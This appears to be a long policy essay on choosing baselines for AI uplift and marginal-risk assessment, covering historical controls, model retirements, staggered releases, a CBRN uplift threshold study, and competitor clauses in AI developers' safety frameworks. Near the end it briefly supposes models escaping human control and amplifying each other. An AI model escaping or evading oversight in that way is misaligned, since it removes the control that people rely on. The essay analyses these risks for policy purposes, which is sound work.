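Some reviews have been more favorable to studies without randomization. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* cites one by Concato and colleagues, who compared 99 studies on five medical topics and found that randomized and observational studies gave very similar results on average. But those observational studies had cohort and case-control designs, which usually compare people from the same period, so the review is weak evidence about groups from different years. Drift is probably faster in AI than in cancer care. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought that even the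 same participants would perform differently six months later, because they would be more used to AI models.

Historical controls can be good enough if the effect is much larger than any plausible drift. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, give the example of a treatment that cures almost everyone who would previously have died. They also recommend using old results to check new ones. If the comparison group in a randomized trial does much worse than similar patients did in the past, they suspect that the apparent benefit is a fluke. AI researchers could use the same check. Suppose a no-AI group scored 15% today, compared with 20% in 2021. The likely reasons would include discouraged participants and lost skills, and a researcher should look into those before reporting an uplift of 45 points.

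### Correcting for the trend

Some medical trials use earlier patients but try to remove the trend first. A platform trial tests several treatments against one shared comparison group, and treatments can join or leave while it runs. When a treatment joins late, part of the comparison group enrolled before it was available, and statisticians call those patients non-concurrent controls. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, analyze a way to use them. It estimates the drift from another treatment that was in the trial throughout, and shifts the earlier patients' results by that amount:

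Estimated comparison score = (1 − w) × today's comparison group + w × (earlier comparison group + change in the other treatment's group)

The weight w depends on the group sizes. If the comparison group and the other treatment's group enroll equal numbers in both periods, w is 1/4, and the estimate has 25% less variance than one based on today's comparison group alone.

An AI trial could work the same way, with new models joining as companies release them. Suppose that when one begins, programmers succeed 55% of the time with X and 25% without AI. X's users then publish its method, and the two scores rise to 60% and 40%. If the rival model then joins and scores 55%, its true uplift over having no AI is 15 points.

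If the researchers can't recruit anyone new to work without AI, they have only the earlier comparison group, and w is 1. X's score has risen by 5 points, so they raise the old comparison score from 25% to 30% and report that the rival adds 25 points, instead of the 30 they would have reported without the correction. If they recruit a new comparison group as large as the others, w falls to 1/4, the estimated comparison score is 37.5%, and the reported uplift is 17.5 points, which is much closer to the truth.

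The correction goes wrong here because it assumes the same trend in every group. Publishing the method gave 15 points to people without AI but only 5 to people with X, who could often rediscover it. (For yes-or-no outcomes, statisticians usually apply the correction to the logarithm of the odds. That would give 29% here instead of 30%, so it doesn't help.)

Bofill Roig and colleagues also consider a version in which the other treatment's group may have its own trend. The estimate then excludes the earlier comparison group, because the researchers cannot tell how its results would have changed. Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*, note that all previous methods assumed equal trends. They propose a compromise that lets the trends differ but pulls them toward one another, though it may not remove all the bias.

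Equal trends are often plausible for drugs, since better nursing helps patients whichever drug they take. Equal trends are less plausible for AI. When people without a model can use its published discoveries, they often have more to gain from them than people who have the model. The correction then tends to leave the comparison score too low and the uplift too high.

### Old tools and present-day people

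Researchers can also rebuild the old conditions and test people in them now. They would give participants laptops with the code editor and software libraries of 2021, block the live web, and provide pages that an archive saved at the time. The software is easy to restore because developers keep old versions of most libraries. The web is harder to restore because an archive has many of the pages but not the search engine that people used to find them. Participants also cannot post a question on a forum as it stood in 2021 and get an answer.

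The larger problem is that participants may remember what they have learned in the years since. With the tools of 2021, a programmer who remembers X's method has a 35% chance of meeting the target instead of 20%. If half the participants remember it, the group's expected success rate will be 27.5%, and the measured uplift of X will be 32.5 points instead of 40. Even a vague memory that a large speedup is possible can help. Researchers could test participants' knowledge and analyze those who don't know the method separately, but programmers who don't know a well-known method may also be weaker or less experienced.

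Other differences lower the score. People who started work in 2024 may never have used the tools of 2021, and older colleagues may have forgotten how to use them. A few weeks of practice would help but would make the trial more expensive.

Researchers can test the reconstruction by including a task that has results from 2021, such as a problem from a company's old hiring test. If today's participants score about as well as people did then, the rebuilt conditions are probably adequate for similar tasks. The problem's solution must never have become public, or participants may remember it.

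A test that limits participants to an earlier year's tools measures, at best, what people with today's knowledge can do with those tools. That is the wrong figure if the baseline is defined to also limit knowledge to what was available that year.

### Models that companies switch off

If the reference year is recent enough to include useful AI models, researchers need those models as well. Later discoveries are easier to exclude in this case, because a preserved copy contains nothing from after its training, as long as it can't search the web. But most leading models run only on computers that their developers control, so researchers lose access when a developer retires a model.

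OpenAI shut down its older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on January 4, 2024, according to its *Deprecations*. When Greenblatt proposed the AI of January 2023 as a baseline later in 2024, outside researchers had already lost access to some of the main models they would have needed. The first version of GPT-4 remained available until March 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after its release, and the remaining versions of GPT-4o in January 2027.

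The developers in METR's first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025 and 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, so nobody can repeat the trial through Anthropic's service, though some cloud companies that sell access to Claude models set their own retirement dates. METR's later pilot used Claude Opus 4.6 as its baseline, and Anthropic may retire that model as early as February 2027. Researchers might then need special access to Opus 4.6 to compare it with a new model and extend a chain of year-by-year comparisons.

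OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires most models, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days. Paskov and colleagues point out that a rigorous trial of long tasks can take months or years from design to completion. A model may therefore become unavailable before the trial ends.

Retired models still exist. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company lasts, and it hopes to make past models available again. It acknowledges that researchers currently lose access to them for comparative studies. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the obstacle is cost, which rises roughly in proportion to the number of models a company keeps running. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which researchers can still apply to use. OpenAI sometimes lets customers arrange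 dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Open-weight models avoid the problem because researchers can run them themselves.

A model can also change while it is still available. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the model his team had chosen began refusing more requests after an update, while they were still designing their trial. They could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants in a trial at once, the comparison remains fair but measures a changing system. Participants' results are no longer comparable if some get the update before others.

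*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version. Researchers often can't do this alone, and some of Paskov's interviewees wanted developers to guarantee fixed versions during a study and give researchers secure access to old ones. A full snapshot would have to include the model's weights and the instructions, safety filters and tools around it, since all of these affect how much the model helps.

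### People who get access later

Companies often release a product in stages, and people still waiting for it can serve as a comparison group. One of Paskov's interviewees called this an underused and fairly cheap opportunity, because companies can't give a new product to everybody at once anyway. Suppose a company releases X in one region in January and in another in April. For three months, programmers in the second region show what people do without X, and nobody has to give up a tool they already have.

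The order of release must not depend on anything that affects results. A delay caused by a shortage of computing capacity in one region would meet this condition. Paskov and colleagues also mention release by tiers of users, but this is riskier, since customers who pay for early access may be better programmers or have more to gain. Researchers can check for existing differences by comparing the two groups before January. People may also change what they do while waiting. A programmer who expects X in April may put off her hardest tasks until then, which would make the second region's results look better or worse than usual, depending on how the researchers measure them.

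The comparison works only while useful knowledge stays in the first region. If X's users publish the method in February and everyone soon learns it, the second region's score rises from 25% to 40% even though nobody there has X. The measured uplift falls from 30 points to 20. Releasing X to whole regions or companies instead of scattered individuals slows the exchange of tips between colleagues, but people without X can still read what its users publish online.

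However, if little else changed in those few weeks, the 15-point rise in the second region is an estimate of how much the discovery helps people without AI. A trial that began in May could not produce this estimate, because everyone would already know the method. Researchers would need to start measuring results in the second region before the publication, so they would have to plan with the company before the release.

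The comparison ends once the second region has X. A staggered release can't recreate the conditions of 2021. It measures only the improvement over what people had just before the release, which is 5 points if programmers in the second region can buy the rival model.

### Fixed levels instead of differences

Evaluators can avoid the difference altogether by checking whether people with the system reach a fixed level, whatever they would have done without it. For example, a company could require extra safeguards for a model if at least half of the programmers using it meet the target. X would need the safeguards at 60%, and so would the rival at 55%. Neither result depends on the other model or on finding people willing to work without AI.

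Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, combine fixed levels with an ordinary comparison. The framework, by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tests whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The procedure is as follows:

1. Recruit people with a little relevant education. For most of the weapon types, this means at least one college-level course but no completed degree in the field.
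2. Define which stages of an attack a plan must cover and how much harm it must aim for.
3. Divide the participants into three groups. One writes a plan using the model. Another writes a plan using only a traditional search engine. The last group also starts with only the search engine, then revises its plans on a second day using the model.
4. Have experts score the plans without knowing which ones the model helped with.
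5. Apply four criteria, and treat the threshold as exceeded only if the model meets all of them.

Gupta and colleagues tried this with 527 participants and a model that Amazon had not yet released.

| Criterion | What the model must do | Weapon types that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | Improve at least one score by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans | Radiological |
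| Expert-level instruction | Teach as well as an experienced educator with a PhD in at least 10% of sampled cases | All four |
| Technical instruction | Give scientific or technical instructions for more than 70% of the plans | All four |
| Reliability | Lead to plans whose estimated chance of success is above a level based on real plots | Radiological |

Only the first criterion requires a "without" condition, which is a search engine with no AI model. In this study, at least, "publicly available" tools therefore exclude rival models, a point Amazon's policy leaves ambiguous.

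A model must meet every criterion to exceed the threshold, so it has to beat the search engine. If later researchers let the comparison group use chatbots, a model could fall below the threshold even though people using it wrote equally dangerous plans. In this study, though, the comparison did not affect the result, because the model met both instruction criteria for every weapon type and the reliability criterion alone would have singled out radiological weapons.

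Replacing the comparison with a fixed level of performance wouldn't show whether the model made the difference. If ordinary progress raised the programmer's chance of success without AI to 50%, a useless model would pass a test that requires half of programmers to succeed with it. Plans from the search-engine group might also pass a reliability test, and the model would then be blamed for something people could already do without it.

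The reliability levels also have their own historical baseline, because Gupta and colleagues derived most of them from a database of past plots, whose perpetrators had the tools of their time. The database has only 42 relevant plots for radiological weapons, three of which led to a release. The test also compares experts' guesses about written plans with the outcomes of real attempts, and the experts may have been too generous or too strict.

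The revised plans are harder to interpret than the new ones. Participants who revised their plans had both the model and four more hours, and nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. Requiring the new plans to improve too partly guards against this. A group that spent the second day with only the search engine would show how much the extra time alone improves the plans.

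Where results approached or exceeded the threshold, Amazon added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when researchers retested it.

### Several baselines in one report

A researcher who doesn't want to rely on one baseline can report several. They can all use the same group with X, so another baseline costs at most one more comparison group. Paskov's interviewees wanted researchers to state each baseline explicitly and to describe the technology or way of working that the AI displaces. With 200 programmers in every group, of whom 60% succeed with X, the results might look like this:

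| Alternative to X | Success without X | Uplift of X (95% interval) | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival model | 55% | 5 points (−5 to 15) | Random assignment this year |
| No AI model, today's web | 40% | 20 points (10 to 30) | Random assignment this year |
| No AI model, before the method was public | 25% | 35 points (26 to 44) | Comparison group from an earlier trial |
| Tools and knowledge of 2021 | 20% | 40 points (31 to 49) | Company records from 2021 |

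The intervals cover only chance variation. The bottom two rows look as precise as the top two, but their comparison groups worked in earlier years, and testing more people would not remove the drift since then. The researcher should label those rows as historical comparisons and add a second estimate if she has one. Suppose she also rebuilt the conditions of 2021 and found an uplift of 32.5 points. If half of her participants already knew the method, that would account for the difference from 40. All four rows also use the same 200 programmers with X, so if that group happened to be unusually good, every uplift in the table is too high.

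She should note beside the table that the 5-point gap between X and the rival may be due to chance, and that the 40-point rise since 2021 includes improvements that may be unrelated to AI.

A table like this also lets people choose which result to emphasize. If a safety policy sets a threshold of 10 points, X's developer will prefer the top row, while its sales department may prefer the bottom one. The researcher should therefore name the deciding row before she collects any data, much as Gupta and colleagues recommend setting all criteria in advance.

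## Fixed and rolling baselines in safety policies

Anyone who writes a safety policy has to choose a baseline in advance and decide whether it will change as AI improves. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, stays the same. A rolling baseline includes whatever is available at the time of each assessment, such as a rival model. Many policies refer to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, as opposed to absolute risk, which is the total.

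### Ten models that add 3 points each

Suppose ten companies release AI models one after another, and each model can help people carry out some kind of attack. Attackers always use the newest model, which raises their chance of success by 3 percentage points over the previous one. Every company's policy is to withhold any model that adds more than 5 points to the baseline.

| Model | Added to a rolling baseline | Added to a fixed baseline |
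|---|---|---|
| First | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third | 3 points | 9 points |
| Tenth | 3 points | 30 points |

None of the ten models fails against a rolling baseline, although the attackers' chance of success has risen by 30 percentage points by the tenth. If the baseline is fixed, the second model fails, and the increase stays at 3 percentage points as long as that developer and all later ones comply.

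A rolling baseline limits how much each release can add but not the total. A company with a model that adds 6 points could pass by releasing a weaker version first and the full one later. A company without a safety policy can also move the baseline for everyone else. If it released a model that added 20 points, other companies could release equally dangerous models and truthfully report that their models added nothing.

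The fixed baseline has its own faults. It also counts progress that has nothing to do with AI, so cheaper laboratory equipment could make even the first model fail. The second developer may also consider this baseline unfair, since its model would have passed if the first had never existed.

A fixed baseline does not always prevent risks from adding up either. It works in the table because each model gives attackers everything the earlier ones did and a little more. But if each of the ten models instead had an independent 3% chance of causing a disaster by accident, each would add 3 points when tested alone against a world without AI, so all ten would pass. The chance of at least one disaster would then be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. To catch this, somebody has to combine the risks from all the models, whichever baseline each company uses.

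### Before and after modern AI

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) reviews developers' safety policies and separates two kinds of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the running example, the rival's 55% is a post-AI baseline and the three lower figures are pre-AI baselines. A pre-AI baseline can still roll in other respects, because a person with today's web but no AI model benefits from other improvements.

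Chen and Alaga found that developers don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. They warn that a shift toward post-AI baselines could make every new model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable, as with the ten models above. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

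Stating the baseline would take a company almost no effort, and would settle whether Amazon's "publicly available" tools include rival models. But a company that openly used a post-AI baseline would still pass all ten models. Only the recommendation about combined risk addresses the risk that accumulates across models, and it is the hardest to follow because each company controls only its own share.

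The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, discusses the same choice in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum says that a fixed baseline is consistent and gives a clear benchmark, but that it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It adds that developers may be unable to keep to a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international rules. A rolling baseline can adapt when threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which small increases in risk from many models compound.

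The Forum leaves the question open. It mentions one approach, in which developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. That would stop a company from falling behind its peers, but companies could still lower their standards together, because the baseline would fall too.

The Forum also distinguishes two decisions that a policy has to cover: whether a model is capable enough to need special safeguards, and whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. The two decisions can have different baselines. In 2025 Anthropic judged a model's risk before safeguards against a fixed baseline of 2023, so a competitor's release could not lower the assessed risk. But Anthropic reserved the right to reconsider which safeguards it required, and possibly reduce them, if a competitor had weaker ones.

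### What companies may do when a rival is less careful

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The clauses in the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks deal most directly with what happens to a company's own safeguards.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause. The April 2025 version, which is the one that sets the 2021 and 2024 reference years, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the conditions. The company must:

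- rigorously confirm that the situation has changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's

The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). Its last condition stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, since neither may go below the other. But it still lets both lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. If that developer blocks 10% of dangerous requests, a company that used to block 95% would satisfy the last condition by blocking 20%, and only its own judgment about overall risk would prevent it from doing so.

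In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still applying the 2025 thresholds on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. The competitor clause offers no relief for a model that is the first of its kind, because no rival has released an equivalent.

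Google DeepMind introduced its clause in February 2025, writing that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision on security against model theft, which let it adjust the recommended security level if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, explains that the update raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It also criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

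Anthropic has changed its baseline the most. Its first policy, in 2023, excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, on the grounds that a catastrophic risk from their models would not make one from Anthropic's acceptable. The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. A broader clause, added in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

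That clause was an exception to a strict rule. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The company dropped this rule in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other companies do not.

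The version in force since July 8, 2026 contains commitments that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.

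No commitment to delay covers the case in between, where at least one careless competitor is close behind, or where Anthropic can't tell. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it found that a rival lacked them. Now it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, so uncertainty, which used to keep the safeguards in place, means that no commitment applies. This could matter soon, because Anthropic declared the research threshold met on November 10, according to Zinner's account of the dispute over it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. With gaps that short, Anthropic would find it hard to get clear evidence that nobody else will "soon" catch up.

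The policy does set some limits. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever competitors do. It would strongly consider a pause even where no commitment applies. If it thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high, but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must explain how its models compare with competitors', how that affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When that reasoning plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help to choose the board.

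Zvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher. He says Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model "if someone else did it first". He credits the company with announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes future coordination between companies harder. A promise can affect what others do if they believe it, so its value extends beyond reducing the risk from the company's own models.

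### The case for looking at rivals

The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard is worth having only for the harm it prevents. If one model refuses an attacker who can get the same help from another within minutes, the refusal may prevent almost no harm. The safeguard still takes staff time, slows releases and blocks some honest requests by mistake. A company that spends heavily on it might do more good by spending the money on something else.

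Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

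The argument is sound only if the attacker really can get the help elsewhere. In the ten-model example, suppose nine models are already out and the tenth developer has a fixed baseline. It must hold back a model that would raise the attackers' chance from 27 to 30 points above where they started. Holding the model back prevents 3 points of risk, not 30, and the company should take that into account when it weighs what it would lose by not releasing it.

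### What a company would have to show

Williams and colleagues break the justification into three steps. A company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge than its capabilities. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders who test a model can't see everything the developer did before release. Two companies may use different techniques that work equally well. Companies seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring how well their own safeguards work, let alone someone else's, and competitive pressure gives them a reason to think poorly of a rival's. A company that overestimates the rival's abilities, or underestimates its safeguards, will lower its own protection when it shouldn't.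 The opposite mistakes leave it with safeguards it didn't need, which is expensive but much less dangerous.

For deliberate misuse, the last step requires at least three conditions. Attackers must know that the unguarded model exists and can help them. They must be able to switch to it easily, which may be hard if it needs special hardware or technical skill. And they must gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

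The running example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose the programmer's task is an attack, X's safeguards block all help with it, and the rival has no safeguards. Attackers succeed 40% of the time with the web alone, 55% with the rival, and 60% with X when its safeguards are off. X's developer is considering switching them off.

| Situation | Success with X's safeguards on | Success with them off | Increase |
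|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers can use the rival, and using both models adds nothing | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| Half don't know of the rival or can't switch to it | 47.5% | 60% | 12.5 points |
| All can use the rival, and both models together give 70% | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Half can't use the rival, and the others get 70% from both | 47.5% | 65% | 17.5 points |

A developer that assumed the top row would report an increase of 5 points, but if the bottom row were true, the real increase would be more than three times as large. Nobody knows what share of would-be attackers follow the AI market closely, and a poorly informed attacker is most likely to try a well-known model.

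The defense is much weaker for accidents, because their number depends on how many people use a model, not on what a determined person could find elsewhere. Suppose that without a safeguard, bad medical advice seriously harms one user in a million each year. If the rival has 1 million users and no safeguard, about one of them is harmed each year. If X has 9 million users and drops its safeguard too, the total rises to about ten, and the nine additional people would be harmed whether or not the rival had a safeguard.

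Similarly, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double the risk from one model. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's behavior, which could make the total risk more than double that from one model.

### What the EU's code permits

Companies that sell advanced models in the EU can follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how to meet duties under the AI Act. The Code separates security measures, which protect a model from theft, from safety measures, which limit what the model does for its users. Williams and colleagues, one of whom was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, say Commitment 6 appears to let companies assess security risks relative to open models. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same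 for safety risks, and the AI Act is ambiguous on the matter.

Policies have good reason to treat protection against theft differently from safety measures. A thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. The comparison is also easier to check, because anyone can test an open-weight model and see that it has no protection against copying. Safety measures, by contrast, affect everyone who uses the model, including people who would never have looked for an alternative.

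Limiting the comparison to open models also prevents a developer from excusing weak security by pointing to another company's closed model that is just as poorly protected. The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so a leading developer could not use them to justify weaker security for a new model until open models caught up.

### One careless company and many careful ones

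Even perfect assessments could lead to worse standards. Suppose ten companies have strong safeguards and one abandons its own. Each of the other nine finds that relaxing its safeguards would add only 3 points, which it considers tolerable. If all nine relax, they add 27 points. Every company has followed its policy, but the least responsible one has set the standard for all. Williams and colleagues call a sudden fall in standards like this a race to the bottom, and compare a gradual one to the story of the frog that supposedly fails to notice the water heating up.

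Other industries don't usually accept such reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does use a rolling baseline, but to raise standards. A new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the requirement becomes stricter as trains get safer. Anthropic has made a somewhat similar commitment. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, although it won't necessarily delay a release.

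Weakening a safeguard because of a competitor also creates a legal risk. The company would struggle to argue in court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable, since it had already recognized the danger and installed the safeguard.

Competition can also strengthen safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices help a company recruit talented people, and competitors copy those practices to win them back. If he is right, a developer that takes its rivals' safeguards as given miscalculates, because its own safeguards affect theirs. Keeping a safeguard that seemed to prevent 5 points of harm might prevent 10 if a rival copied it. The evidence is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he acknowledges that leading the field, which gives a company more influence over its rivals, also speeds the field up.

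Anthropic has recently slowed down without waiting for its competitors. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed training its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on later ones. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, so the delay is some evidence against the claim that no company can risk slowing down alone, though it doesn't show how long a company could continue to do so.

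### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, rejects marginal risk as a justification altogether. He asks readers to imagine a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct would not become acceptable because another laboratory was just as careless. He argues that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but hardly when everybody's life is at stake. He also thinks the idea discourages cooperation. In his view, developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and a norm of counting only the risk one adds oneself makes the lack of an agreement seem normal.

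Krueger's practical objections resemble the arithmetic above. A company can make each increase as small as it likes by taking smaller, more frequent steps, and ten companies that each add 1% a month together add about 10%. A cap on the rate of increase would solve the problem of small steps, but Krueger had not seen anyone propose one. He also points out that there are only three to ten leading developers, so if the total risk is unacceptable, one developer's share of a third or a tenth probably is too.

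The laboratory example is a strong reply to a company that calls its risk small because others pose the same risk, but it is not really an argument against calculating marginal risk. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21% chance. The second adds about 10 percentage points, nearly as much as the first, so a correct marginal calculation also shows that its risk is unacceptable. The company's argument works only where one source of danger can substitute for another, as when an attacker needs just one helpful model.

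One person who replied to Krueger gave an example of a far worse situation in which the marginal risk is still small. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and whichever builds one first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and about 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than 3 points, rather than a third of the total, because the others would probably have caused the catastrophe anyway. Under the policy in the ten-model example, the third developer could go ahead.

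Krueger accepted the correction and said he would edit his argument. The simple division is more accurate for smaller risks. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would add 0.98 percentage points to a total of 2.97%. Krueger also noted that with risks as large as 80%, even a selfish developer would hardly want to go first, so the main problem would be coordination, because everyone would be better off holding back if they could trust the others to do the same.

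Although the correction weakens his estimate, it arguably strengthens his case by showing that a rolling baseline can be most permissive when the total danger is greatest. The person who made the correction also agreed that such a calculation leaves out the chance of an agreement and the greater likelihood that somebody breaks one as more developers join.

Another reply was that Krueger had missed the real argument, because people who work at AI companies defend themselves by saying that they improve the odds of a good future, not that they add little risk. Amodei, for example, writes that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk compared with a world where it didn't exist. Krueger answered that he was objecting to marginal risk becoming an established concept in policy, where it can justify risks that nobody should take, and not to particular people's reasons. The two sides can easily end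 up arguing about different things, since an employee may sincerely believe that her company makes the world safer while its written policy lets it relax its safeguards when a competitor does.

### Which decisions each baseline suits

A rolling baseline suits a decision that leaves everything else in place. When a hospital considers replacing an existing procedure with an AI system, patients will get one or the other, so the hospital needs to know whether the AI system would be worse. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) recommends comparing a new system with the process it would replace, partly because the true outcomes needed to measure absolute risk are often unavailable. A long series of replacements, each slightly worse than the one before, would still add up, so it helps to keep the original procedure's record as a second reference.

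A rolling baseline also suits a single developer's release decision, because the developer can withhold only its own model. But the developer should use the lower rows of the attackers' table unless it has evidence for the top row. The marginal figure is a poor guide when the developer's choice affects what rivals do, or when the danger grows with the number of users.

A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a model counts as dangerous at all. Otherwise the answer depends on which developer reached a given capability first, as it did with X and its rival. People outside the companies who prepare for attacks, by stockpiling vaccines or repairing software, also need to know how capable attackers have become in total, regardless of which company added the latest 3 points.

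Fixed limits on the total should be set by a body with authority over every developer. Anthropic wants outside bodies to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, ideally through national regulation that countries harmonize. In the ten-model example, a regulator could allow up to 5 points for any one model and 15 for all of them together. The first five models would pass, but the sixth would exceed the limit by taking the total to 18.

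The regulator would then have to decide who may use the remaining room. Allocating it first come, first served would reward companies that rushed. The regulator could instead require better safeguards from the five developers already on the market. If these brought the total down from 15 points to 10, the sixth model could be released without breaking either limit.
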